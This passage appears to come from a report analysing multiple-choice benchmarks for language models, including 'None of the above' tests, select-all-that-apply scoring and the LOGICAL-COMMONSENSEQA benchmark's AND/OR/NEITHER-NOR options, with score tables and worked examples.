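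Models often change their answer when the options appear in a different order, so one correct answer may be luck. Wang and colleagues therefore tested each model on every question with the options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and kept only the questions it got right every time. Each of the seven models had its own set of questions, on which it scored 100% in multiple-choice format by construction.

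The team then turned each option into a yes-or-no question. In a separate test, they replaced the right option with "None of the above". These are the zero-shot results for five of the models on MMLU questions:

| Model | Right options accepted | Wrong options rejected | "None of the above" chosen when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | 18.3% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 22.6% |
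| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 24.7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 60.3% |

LLaMA 3 70B accepted 58.3% of the wrong options, on questions where it had never chosen a wrong option from the list. It accepted right options far more often, so its verdicts weren't random, but it said yes much too easily. Its accuracy on right options and its accuracy on wrong options average 69.5%, compared with 84.1% for ChatGPT-4o and 50% for a model that always said yes.

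Some of the "wrong" options may have been defensible. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) estimate in *WiCkeD* that about 20% of MMLU questions have a second option that would be acceptable if the best one were missing. If each of those questions has one such option among its three wrong ones, these options make up about 7% of all wrong options, far too few to explain LLaMA's 58.3%.

This is good evidence for premise 4 as it applies to models from 2024, at least for exam knowledge.

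### The least incorrect option

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model picks the option it finds least incorrect, without treating the others as wrong. That is, it ranks the options without reaching a verdict on any of them. They tested this hypothesis in four ways, some more convincing than others.

The best of these tests replaced the correct option with meaningless text and included an instruction that the models could reply "no answer". ChatGPT-4o gave that reply on about 60% of questions and ChatGPT-4o-mini on about 33%. On the rest, they chose an option they had never chosen when the correct one was available.

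Another check compared how confidently the open models said yes to right and wrong options. Their confidence in the wrong option they were surest about was 84% to 99% of their confidence in the right one. But the comparison included only wrong options that the model had accepted, so the difference was likely to be small anyway.

The other two checks used questions the models had got wrong. When the team let them select several options, they included the right one 79% to 94% of the time, though a model that selected every option would have scored 100%. When the team replaced the option a model had wrongly chosen with meaningless text, the model switched to the right answer 31% to 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three remaining options.

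A rival explanation for some of these results is that models choose a bad option because the prompt tells them to choose. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models simple sums with two wrong answers and the instruction to respond only with A or B. GPT-4o got every sum right when one option was correct, but almost never objected when neither was. The team then replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time, though they are unlikely to have considered a noun a partly correct answer to a sum.

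A warning that the answer might not be among the options raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of objecting from 0.1% to 99%. Góral and colleagues found a similar tendency to follow the instruction in a parallel study with people.

A forced choice reveals little about how a model would judge each answer separately. The yes-or-no results are stronger evidence of poor judgment, because the models could have answered "no". A general tendency to agree could have inflated the number of yeses, but a model with that tendency still judges answers poorly.

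### None of the above

Adding "None of the above" to the options lets the model reject all the others. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models this way on MMLU, with chain-of-thought prompting. They used only questions with one definite answer. For example, they excluded a question whose answer was "a fetus", because "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice once that option is removed.

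Scores typically fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the right answer, but hardly changed when it replaced a distractor. The models could ignore the phrase but often failed to choose it when it was correct.

People also score lower when "None of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which this change cut students' average score from 61.4% to 41.8%, a drop of about a third. Gemini 1.5 Pro also lost a third of its score (90.1% to 60.3%), and DeepSeek-V3 lost slightly less (90.8% to 65.7%). The comparison is rough, because the students took a different test and knew less of the material to begin with, but it still makes a fall of this size poor evidence that a model lacks an ability that people have.

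Models' trouble with "None of the above" seems to be partly habit. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B on questions that included this option, and its score when the option was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its score on ordinary questions barely changed, so it probably hadn't learned many new facts. But its score when the option was offered but wrong fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. The training had largely made the model more likely to choose "None of the above", although its combined score still improved.

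Familiar names can also lead a model to choose the wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B chose a correct "None of the above" on only 3.2% of questions from one dataset and picked a popular name on 67.5%.

#### Sums and everyday questions

The drop depends heavily on the subject. In Tam and colleagues' study, it was 18% for college mathematics and 61% for questions about human aging. In mathematics, a model can work out the answer first and then check whether it is listed.

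Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, found that GPT-4o scored 97.7% on 300 school arithmetic problems when the right option was "Something else" and 91.3% when it was one of the listed numbers. It also rejected 97.3% of wrong answers in true-or-false form. Smaller models scored much lower when "Something else" was right, with GPT-3.5 at only 16.7% and Gemma 7B at 2.0%.

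GPT-4o's result can overstate how well it reasons, since a model that miscalculates will often find its wrong answer missing from the list and choose "Something else" as a result of the error. On a set of short deduction problems, GPT-4o correctly chose "Something else" 83.7% of the time, but its reasoning was right on only 41.8%.

WiCkeD is the closest of these tests to the report's main subject because it includes CommonsenseQA. Elhady and colleagues removed one option at random from each question in six benchmarks and added "None of the above", which became the correct answer if the removed option had been correct. The average score of 18 open models fell from 70.8% to 58.5%.

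That effect is bigger than it looks, because "None of the above" is right on only one question in five in a five-option test like CommonsenseQA. A model that normally scored 80% and never chose it would lose only about 16 points. Elhady and colleagues don't report a separate score for CommonsenseQA, but the 14 models with separate results on the three MMLU-type benchmarks dropped by an average of only 5.6 points there. Their average drop on the other three benchmarks, which include CommonsenseQA, must therefore have been well above 12 points.

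This method works poorly on everyday questions. Elhady and colleagues left a question unchanged if their classifier found a second acceptable answer, which it did for only 3.7% of CommonsenseQA questions. The human ratings that Palta and colleagues collected suggest the figure is much higher, since the best distractor was rated slightly better than "plausible" on average. In the question about watching a film with friends, removing the gold answer leaves other acceptable ones, and a model that picks one of them has judged correctly but loses the point. Some of the drop on CommonsenseQA therefore comes from the answer key, but nobody has measured how much.

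#### Newer models

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, applied the main idea of Wang and colleagues' experiment to newer models. They used 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each, and for each model they looked at the questions it had answered correctly in every one of several runs. They then removed the correct option and let the model reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt told the model to abstain if no option was valid, and said that it would lose a point for a wrong choice but not for abstaining.

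GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, compared with 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 45.5% for the small model GPT-4.1-nano. Changing the penalty made almost no difference, but changing the wording of the instruction did. Gemini-3.0-Flash chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time with the explicit instruction and 31.2% when the prompt mentioned only the penalty.

The results were worse outside mathematics. GPT-5-mini scored 94.0% on 340 MMLU questions from many subjects when the right option was present. When it was removed, the model chose a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had reliably answered correctly, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. Kim and Jung tested only two models on the MMLU questions, which also differ from the mathematics questions in other ways, such as the number of options. Some questions may still have a second defensible answer, although Kim and Jung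 tried to remove these. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence for premise 4, because the model had a high score, explicit permission to reject every option and a reason to do so.

### When every answer has to be right

Some tests give credit only when a model gets a whole set of answers right. These joint scores are lower than scores for single answers, and often startlingly so, but much of the difference comes from errors adding up, as they do for separate verdicts. If the errors are independent and each answer is right with probability *p*, then *n* answers are all right with probability *p*ⁿ:

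| Each answer right | 2 answers | 5 answers | 10 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 44% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 72% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 85% |

Errors are rarely independent. If they all fall in the same few sets, the joint score can be as high as *p*. If no set contains more than one error, the joint score falls to its minimum, 1 − *n*(1 − *p*). For five answers at 95%, the joint score therefore lies between 75% and 95%.

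When the tester calculates the joint score from the model's separate answers, the model never combines them, so a fall from 95% to 77% can't show that the model is bad at combining answers.

#### Selecting all that apply

*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applied joint scoring to 1,604 "select all that apply" (SATA) questions, each with at least two correct options. Most have 6 to 15 options, of which three or four are correct on average. The questions cover areas such as law, biomedicine, news and toxic comments. LOGICAL-SATA, a later test with compound options, was built from these questions.

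The main measure is exact match, the share of questions on which the model selects every correct option and nothing else. The best of the 27 models, OpenAI's o3, reached 41.8%. A model can score this low while judging most options correctly, since one that judged each of ten options correctly 92% of the time would get all ten right only 43% of the time. On average, 87.5% of the options o3 selected were correct, and it found 81.2% of the correct ones. Non-experts reached an exact match of 17.9%, so the low scores partly reflect how hard the questions are.

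Xu and colleagues also measured two kinds of bias. One is a tendency to avoid certain answer letters even when the options they label are correct. The models showed more of this bias than random selection would produce. Even Gemini 2.5, which showed the least, found correct options less often than usual when they were labeled M.

The other is a tendency to select the wrong number of options. Nearly all the models chose too few. Although 89.6% of Llama 3.1 70B's selections were correct, it selected 1.1 too few on average, so its exact match was only 17.9%. No model chose the right number on more than 48% of questions. Xu and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from training and testing on questions with one correct answer.

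Wang and colleagues' models made the opposite mistake. The earlier LLaMA 3 70B accepted too many options when it judged them one at a time, while Llama 3.1 70B selected too few from a list. The questions and models differ, but the contrast suggests that how readily a model accepts an answer depends a lot on the format.

One follow-up experiment is directly relevant to premise 4. When Xu and colleagues told three models how many options were correct, their average exact match rose from 33.0% to 54.0%. A model that knows there are four correct options can rank all the options and take the top four without judging whether each is correct. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be deciding how many options to select, though knowing the number is useful information that would help people too. Having the models work through the options one by one didn't help, and exact match was 30.5%.

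Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, found a similar gap in three "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. On lists with several correct options, they ranked every correct option above every wrong one 52% to 85% of the time. Munot then chose, with hindsight, the single cut-off that best separated correct options from wrong ones across each dataset. Even that cut-off picked out exactly the correct set only 34% to 64% of the time.

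A cut-off can find the exact set of correct options only if the ranking already puts them all on top, so it can never score higher than the ranking. The probabilities must also add up to one, so two good options split the probability that one would get alone. For a fairer test of verdicts, Munot asked the models a yes-or-no question about each option. Ranking the options by the probability of "yes" put all the correct ones on top in 42% to 76% of cases, but the best cut-off found the exact set in only 24% to 54%. So the models often ranked the options correctly without a consistent standard for which were good enough.

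#### Pairs of opposite sentences

An older test, *COM2SENSE* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2021), allows a cleaner comparison of ranking and verdicts on everyday matters. Crowd workers wrote about 4,000 pairs of sentences that differ by a few words, with one true and the other false. In one pair, the true sentence is that if we drop milk on the floor, it is better to clean it up with a mop than a broom, and the false one replaces "milk" with "cereal". The model judges each sentence separately, and pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gets both right.

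The best model, UnifiedQA-3B, judged 71.3% of single sentences correctly, and both sentences correctly in 51.3% of pairs. If its errors were independent, it would get about 51% of pairs right (0.713²), so the pairwise score adds almost no information to the single-sentence score. People scored 96.5% on single sentences and 95.0% on pairs.

The two scores together also show how often a model contradicted itself. Since the sentences in a pair have opposite answers, a model that gets exactly one right must have given both the same verdict. UnifiedQA-3B did this on about 40% of pairs, and people did it on about 3%. BERT-base did it on 78%, which is why its pairwise accuracy was only 12.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

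Singh and colleagues also let another model, DeBERTa-large, see both sentences and choose the true one. It scored 70.6%, compared with 63.5% when it judged sentences one at a time. The 7-point gap is a fair comparison because the sentences are the same and guessing gets 50% either way. Singh and colleagues think that surface clues are easier to exploit when both sentences are in view. The model may also do better because choosing between two sentences requires no cut-off between true and false. These are small models from 2021, and the writers earned a bonus for sentences that fooled a similar model.

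#### Repeated and varied questions

The newest joint scores come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Its 544 questions, many about images, are meant to be easy for people. They form 136 families of four, with the same task but different wording or details. Models give one answer to each question rather than a verdict on each option, so the test measures whether a model that can answer correctly does so reliably.

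Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four of those six runs, drawn at random, would all be right. If a model was right *c* times, this chance is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A model that was right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible draws contain no errors, so its four-run score is 33%. Multiplying the four-run scores for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

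The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 86% on average when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%, though it lost 2.5 points of the second score because it refused to answer some questions.

These joint scores are much higher than independent errors would produce. If each of the 16 answers had independently had a 97.8% chance of being correct, GPT-6.2 Astra would have got a whole family right only 70% of the time. It did better because its errors clustered. When it failed a question, it usually failed it on every run.

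Errors on different versions of a question clustered much less. GPT-6.2 Astra's average score for four runs of one question was 97.5%, so its family score would be 90.4% if errors on the four versions were independent. Its actual family score was only 2 points higher. For the top 12 models, the difference was between 1.9 and 7.8 points. A model that lacked the ability to do a task would tend to fail all four versions, but when these models made errors, they mostly failed only one.

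The results provide little evidence about common sense in particular, because only 16 of the 544 questions are in the category for commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so error rates on ordinary questions are probably lower.

These results also don't show that people are more reliable than models. Individuals got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody gave them the other three versions of each question. If they were equally accurate on those and their errors were independent, they would get all four versions right only 68% of the time.

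## How two answers are joined into one option

A model can answer a select-all-that-apply question by judging each option separately. To test whether it can combine those judgments, the tester has to write the question or the options so that they require it.

Two earlier projects did the joining in the question. Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *VQA-LOL*, used "and", "or" and "not" to combine yes-or-no questions about the same image. For a photo that shows beer and a man without shoes, the answer to "Is there beer and is the man wearing shoes?" is no. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs*, joined events from a graph of everyday causes and effects. Some questions in their dataset, COM2, describe two events and ask for something that could follow from both. Joining facts by rule was unreliable, as human checkers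 accepted the answer drawn from the graph only 52.1% of the time.

Each item in Junias and Pacheco's LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA has a question and four compound options, each made of two atomic answers joined by an operator. In a follow-up paper, *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) give the example of what you would use to write on a whiteboard. "A marker AND chalk" is wrong because chalk doesn't work on a whiteboard, while "a marker AND a dry-erase pen" is right.

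### The three operators

The table shows when a compound option is right (1) or wrong (0), based on whether each of its atomic answers is plausible (1) or implausible (0).

| First answer | Second answer | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An option that joins two answers with AND is right if both are plausible, one with OR is right if at least one is plausible, and one with NEITHER/NOR is right if neither is plausible. NEITHER/NOR is the opposite of OR, so for any pair of answers, exactly one of those two options is right.

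OR includes the case where both answers are plausible. For a question about what could have a hot handle, the gold answer in the OR version is "metal saucepan OR baking tray", and both are reasonable. The benchmark has no operator for "one or the other but not both", so it can't express whether two answers are mutually exclusive, even though Junias and Pacheco criticize single-answer benchmarks for hiding this.

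### Plausible is not the same as true

Junias and Pacheco say that these are "not strict propositional operators". The table above follows the rules of ordinary logic, but a 1 in it means plausible rather than true.

The benchmark marks a compound option right or wrong according to whether each part is a plausible answer to the question. In one item, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the question is where he might go. The option "local events AND social venues" is right because each place is a reasonable answer by itself, although as a strict statement about his movements it would be true only if he went to both. If Sammy actually went to a café, "NEITHER local events NOR train platforms" would be strictly true, but the benchmark counts it as wrong because local events are a plausible place for him to go.

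Plausibility is a matter of degree, but the benchmark's labels are only 1 or 0. A graded version could work as follows, though this is purely an illustration and not how the benchmark scores anything. If *a* and *b* are the plausibilities of the two answers, between 0 and 1, then:

- *a* AND *b* gets the lower of the two, min(*a*, *b*)
- *a* OR *b* gets the higher, max(*a*, *b*)
- NEITHER *a* NOR *b* gets 1 − max(*a*, *b*)

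In the cardboard-box example, Model X rated "marker" at 0.95 and "spoon" at 0.05. "Marker AND spoon" therefore gets 0.05, "marker OR spoon" gets 0.95, and "NEITHER marker NOR spoon" gets 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, these rules match the truth table as long as no rating is exactly 0.5.

Other graded rules can give a different result. In one comparison in their follow-up paper, Junias and Pacheco score AND by multiplying the two answers' scores. Two answers rated 0.7 are each acceptable, but the combined option scores 0.49, just below the cut-off.

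Like the benchmark's AND, both rules miss conflicts between two answers. Gokhale and colleagues use the Fréchet inequalities from probability theory. If two events have probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability that both happen lies between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*). For example, if a guest has a 50% chance of driving to a party and a 40% chance of drinking heavily there, the chance of both could be anything from 0% to 40% based on those numbers alone.

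### From 5,000 questions to 19,996 items

Junias and Pacheco took a sample of 5,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and built the new options in three stages.

In the first stage, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received each question with its original right and wrong answers, then wrote four to six new plausible answers and four to six new implausible ones. It was instructed to write plausible answers that take several steps of reasoning to recognise, and implausible ones that fit the topic but fail on something subtle, such as a wrong purpose or a missing condition. Each answer also had to make sense without the others.

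In the second stage, the same model edited the lists, removing answers that were false, inconsistent or easy to settle by matching keywords. It also rewrote the wrong answers as near misses, which meet most of the question's requirements but fail on one causal, temporal or practical detail. Each question then had three plausible and four implausible answers. One question dropped out at this stage, leaving 4,999.

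In the third stage, a program paired the answers by fixed rules, without any further use of a language model. Seven answers make 21 possible pairs. Three of these contain two plausible answers, 12 contain one, and six contain none. The number of right and wrong pairs therefore depends heavily on the operator:

| Operator | Right pairs | Wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 3 | 18 |
| OR | 15 | 6 |
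| NEITHER/NOR | 6 | 15 |

Each item has one right pair of answers and three wrong pairs. In an OR item, both answers in every wrong pair are implausible. In a NEITHER/NOR item, every wrong pair contains at least one plausible answer, and the right pair contains none.

Every question appears in four items. Three each use one operator for all their options (AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR). In the fourth, the MIXED condition, the program assigns operators to the options at random. In one MIXED item, Sarah accidentally took poison from a cabinet, and the model must say what she thought it was. "Herbal cold remedy" is plausible, but "sports hydration drink" is not. One option joins these two answers with AND and another with OR, so the model must consider the operator to see that only the OR option is right.

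The 4,999 questions give 19,996 items, a quarter in each condition. Junias and Pacheco use 11,996 for training, 6,000 for development (choosing settings before the final test) and 2,000 for testing. The test items come from only 500 questions, so an error in interpreting one question can lead to up to four wrong answers. The test set is therefore less informative than 2,000 separate questions would be.

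### How people checked the answers

Two annotators checked the 1,750 atomic answers for 250 of the 500 test questions. The 1,000 items built from these questions form the human-validated half of the test set.

The annotators saw each answer with its existing label. They said whether they believed a "correct" answer was valid or an "incorrect" one was wrong, and whether most adults would agree. Junias and Pacheco call these two judgments awareness and consensus, after Whiting and Watts, although they use "awareness" for the annotator's own view and not for the guess about other people.

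The annotators replied "yes", "no" or "maybe" and had to explain every "no" or "maybe" in a comment. They were instructed to rely on what an average adult knows without special training, and to reply "maybe" if an answer was plausible only in rare or contrived circumstances. A third reviewer settled all disagreements and every "maybe".

This check was probably too lenient. Seeing the label first makes it easier to accept, and disagreeing took more work than agreeing because it required a comment. Palta and colleagues' raters, by contrast, rated each answer from scratch.

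How well the two annotators agreed depends on the statistic used. The published paper reports a Gwet's AC2 of 0.84 for the annotators' own views and 0.91 for their guesses about other people, where 1 is perfect agreement. In another version of the paper, Junias and Pacheco report a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, which they describe as moderate. Both statistics adjust for chance agreement, but kappa can be low even when people nearly always agree, if almost all their replies are the same. That may well have happened here, since "yes" always meant accepting the existing label. AC2 is less sensitive to this, and the version they used also gives partial credit when one person says "yes" and the other "maybe".

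### One question in three versions

Junias and Pacheco show the question about Sammy with each of the three operators. The table also labels each atomic answer 1 for plausible or 0 for implausible. The gold answer is B in all three versions.

| | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | social venues (1) AND quiet retreats (0) | quiet retreats (0) OR empty parks (0) | NEITHER local events (1) NOR train platforms (0) |
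| B | local events (1) AND social venues (1) | local events (1) OR empty parks (0) | NEITHER sports arenas (0) NOR train platforms (0) |
| C | sports arenas (0) AND quiet retreats (0) | sports arenas (0) OR empty parks (0) | NEITHER social venues (1) NOR sports arenas (0) |
| D | sports arenas (0) AND train platforms (0) | train platforms (0) OR empty parks (0) | NEITHER social venues (1) NOR quiet retreats (0) |

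The labels follow from the answer key. In the OR version, A, C and D are wrong, so every answer in them must be implausible. B is right and "empty parks" is implausible, so "local events" must be plausible. The AND version then shows that "social venues" is plausible too.

The benchmark labels sports arenas and train platforms implausible, which is odd because both are places where one finds a lot of people. Someone who considers them plausible would find two correct options in the AND version (B and D), three in the OR version (B, C and D), and none in the NEITHER/NOR version.

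The labels may reflect the benchmark's origins. Hugging Face's *commonsense qa*, an online copy of CommonsenseQA, lists "race track" and "populated areas" among the original options for this question. In a single-answer test, "race track" can be a fair distractor simply because "populated areas" is better, but a wrong answer in the new benchmark has to be implausible in its own right. GPT-4o-mini was given the original distractors when it wrote new ones, and "sports arenas" is close to "race track".

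### When ranking is still enough

A few items can be answered without everyday knowledge. Only one option is right, so an answer that appears in two OR options must be implausible, since otherwise both options would be right. One OR item asks what horses do to get energy. Resting in stables, playing in fields and nibbling on flowers each appear in more than one option, so all three must be implausible. That leaves grazing on pasture, which appears only in option A, so A must be right.

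In their follow-up paper, Junias and Pacheco looked for such items by trying every combination of labels. They found 43, or 4.3% of the human-validated half, and 42 of these were OR items. This is too few to affect overall scores much.

A more important limitation is that many of the other items don't require verdicts. Junias and Pacheco argue that a model can't succeed by scoring each option independently, but this is too strong when all four options share an operator. Suppose that a model ranks every plausible answer above every implausible one, with no idea where the cut-off lies. It can then solve:

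- an AND item by choosing the option whose worse answer ranks highest
- an OR item by choosing the option whose better answer ranks highest
- a NEITHER/NOR item by choosing the option whose better answer ranks lowest

This demands more than CommonsenseQA does, because the model must understand the operator and rank several answers correctly, not just find the best one. But the model still doesn't have to judge whether any individual answer is correct. In principle, it could get full marks on three quarters of the benchmark without doing so.

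MIXED items can require a cut-off. Take the two imaginary models from the cardboard-box example, which rank all five answers in the same order. Under the graded rules above, they would score the options of an invented MIXED item as follows:

| Option | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| pen AND crayon | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| NEITHER pen NOR crayon | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| marker AND spoon | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| pencil AND spoon | 0.05 | 0.01 |

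Model X correctly chooses "pen AND crayon". Model Y rates pens and crayons below 0.5 and chooses "NEITHER pen NOR crayon". Unlike the original single-answer question, this item separates the two models, because it offers both an AND option and a NEITHER/NOR option. A MIXED item with only AND and OR options would not necessarily separate them, since a model again only needs to rank plausible answers above implausible ones. In such an item, the answer that decides an option's score is plausible if the option is right and implausible if it is wrong.

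## How models score on compound options

Junias and Pacheco compare one model's scores, those of LLaMA-3.1-8B, on CommonsenseQA and their own benchmark. They used zero-shot prompts and the human-validated half of the test set, about 250 items per condition. Chance accuracy is 20% on CommonsenseQA and 25% on compound options, so the last column rescales each score as (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance), which makes guessing 0% and a perfect score 100%.

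| Test | Accuracy | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2% | 65 |
| AND | 72.0% | 63 |
| OR | 62.2% | 50 |
| MIXED | 42.7% | 24 |
| NEITHER/NOR | 13.9% | −15 |

Scores do not drop on AND options. Even after the adjustment, the gap is smaller than the sampling error of nearly six points either way on 250 items. An AND option is right only if both its parts are plausible, so this result weakens the claim that single-answer scores hide an inability to judge two answers together. Support for that claim has to come from the other three conditions.

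The comparison is also loose. The questions come from CommonsenseQA, but the answers are new and the wrong ones are near misses, so some of the ten-point drop on OR could come from harder answers. LLaMA-3.1-8B's 72.2% is a modest score by now. Duan and colleagues' 2026 model SII-Decision-4B, which is half the size, scored 82.5% on their CommonsenseQA sample. So LLaMA-3.1-8B isn't one of the high-ranking models that premise 4 is about.

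### Larger and newer models

Junias and Pacheco tested four more models with the same prompts, though they give no CommonsenseQA scores for them. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.3-70B are open models, and the two Gemini models are Google's. These are macro-F1 scores on the human-validated items, with the average of the three single-operator conditions added for comparison with MIXED:

| Model | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR | Average of these three | MIXED |
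|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 71.9 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 49.1 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.6 | 68.9 | 12.9 | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 80.9 | 70.9 | 13.4 | 55.1 | 53.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 84.1 | 76.7 | 23.5 | 61.4 | 60.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 82.5 | 70.1 | 39.6 | 64.1 | 61.8 |

Larger models score much higher on AND but only slightly higher on NEITHER/NOR. In their follow-up paper, Junias and Pacheco tested LLaMA models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Between the smallest and largest models, the AND score rose from 49.8 to 81.6, while the NEITHER/NOR score rose from 11.4 to 17.1.

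Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the newest model tested, is the only one that scored clearly above the guessing level on NEITHER/NOR (39.6%), although it did no better than Gemini-2.5-Flash on AND or OR. It also leads by a smaller margin on the half of the test set that nobody checked by hand (32.9% against 24.2%). So the newest model has less trouble with NEITHER/NOR, but its score is still poor. People scored 70% in a small trial, and models fine-tuned on the benchmark scored 85% to 90%.

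The table gives little support for Junias and Pacheco's claim that the MIXED condition amplifies the models' weaknesses. For four of the five models, the MIXED score is within three points of the average of the other three conditions, about as expected if each MIXED item is as hard as its gold option's operator. LLaMA-3.1-8B scores seven points below its average, but the gap disappears in the follow-up paper's rerun (45.0 for the average, 46.3 for MIXED). This comparison assumes that the gold options in MIXED items use the three operators about equally often. If they do, mixing the operators adds little difficulty of its own, and MIXED scores are low mainly because some gold options use NEITHER/NOR.

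The same pattern appears in questions that require almost no common sense. LOGICAL-SATA, which Junias and Pacheco built for the follow-up paper, combines answers to questions about a given passage. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 69.0 on AND, 60.5 on OR, 38.5 on MIXED and 15.2 on NEITHER/NOR.

### Worse than guessing

Random guessing would get a quarter of the NEITHER/NOR items right, or about 62 of 250. LLaMA-3.1-8B got about 35 right. Guessing would produce a score that low less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the model must systematically prefer wrong options.

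Invalid replies alone don't explain the model's low score. The model often replied with something other than a letter, which Junias and Pacheco count as wrong. In their follow-up paper, they instead read the answer from the probabilities of the four letters, so every answer was valid, and the model still scored only 13.0%.

The other is a bias toward certain letters. The model does have this bias. On NEITHER/NOR items, it chose A 39.9% of the time with no examples in the prompt, and D 44.2% of the time with three. But if the gold answers are spread evenly across the four letters, a model that always chooses A scores 25%, not 13.9%, so letter bias can reduce a score to chance but can't easily push it lower.

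DeBERTa-v3-base, a small older model, scored 27.2% on NEITHER/NOR without fine-tuning, nearly double LLaMA-3.3-70B's 14.0%. DeBERTa also scored 27.2% on AND, so it was evidently guessing. A model can score below guessing only if it distinguishes plausible answers from implausible ones and applies that distinction in reverse.

### Choosing the most plausible pair

One simple rule that would do this is to ignore the operator, add up the plausibility of the two answers in each option, and pick the option with the highest total. Junias and Pacheco did not test this rule, but its results follow from how they pair the answers.

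Start with a respondent who has perfect yes-or-no knowledge, and rates every plausible answer 1 and every implausible one 0:

| Condition | Total for the right pair | Totals for the wrong pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 0 or 1 | always right |
| OR | 1 or 2 | 0 | always right |
| NEITHER/NOR | 0 | 1 or 2 | always wrong |

In the question about where Sammy might go to find people, the totals for options A to D are 1, 2, 0 and 0 in the AND version and 0, 1, 0 and 0 in the OR version. The rule picks B, the correct answer, in both. In the NEITHER/NOR version, the totals are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the rule could pick any option except B, which is again correct.

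This respondent would score 100% on AND, 100% on OR and 0% on NEITHER/NOR without reading the words that join the answers. The actual scores of 72.0%, 62.2% and 13.9% look like a noisy version of this pattern.

To score 13.9% on NEITHER/NOR items, LLaMA-3.1-8B would have to follow the rule on 44% of them if it guessed on the rest, since a quarter of the remaining 56% is about 14%. If it answered all the others correctly, it would have to follow the rule on 86%. If the rule is right at all, the true figure is probably between these two. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's accuracy of 39.9% is too high for any mixture of guessing and following the rule, so it must apply the operator at least some of the time.

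The rule is one reason to expect AND items to be slightly easier than OR items. Mistakes are most likely when a wrong pair's total is only one point below the right pair's. If the program draws pairs at random from those available, an average of 2 of the three wrong options in an AND item are this close, compared with 2.4 in an OR item. This difference is small and may not account for a ten-point gap.

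A model could also ignore the operator by judging each pair only by its better answer. Like the highest-total rule, this would get OR right and NEITHER/NOR wrong, but it would do badly on AND, because a pair with one plausible answer would look as good as a pair with two. With ties broken at random, it would score about 36% on AND. The small model Flan-T5-base, without fine-tuning, scored 37.2% on AND, 65.2% on OR and 16.8% on NEITHER/NOR, which fits this rule better than the highest-total rule. The larger models don't fit it, because they did best on AND.

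### Where the AND and OR errors come from

With perfect yes-or-no knowledge the highest-total rule makes no mistakes on AND or OR, yet the models make plenty. Some of these are surely plain misjudgments of single answers. But the rule also produces errors by itself once plausibility is a matter of degree. In these invented cases, an answer counts as plausible if its rating is above 0.5:

| Condition | Right pair | Its total | Wrong pair | Its total |
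|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.70 and 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.98 and 0.45 | 1.43 |
| OR | 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.49 and 0.48 | 0.97 |

In the AND case, one excellent answer makes up for a second answer rated just below the cut-off. In the OR case, the ratings of two near misses add up to more than those of one good answer and one very poor one. The rule picks the wrong option in both cases, even though every rating is on the correct side of the cut-off. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to write near misses, so close totals like these should be common.

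With graded ratings, the rule also gets a few NEITHER/NOR items right by accident. If the right pair is rated 0.49 and 0.48, and each wrong pair is rated 0.60 and 0.05, the rule picks the right pair because it has the highest total. That would help explain why the scores are around 14% and not zero.

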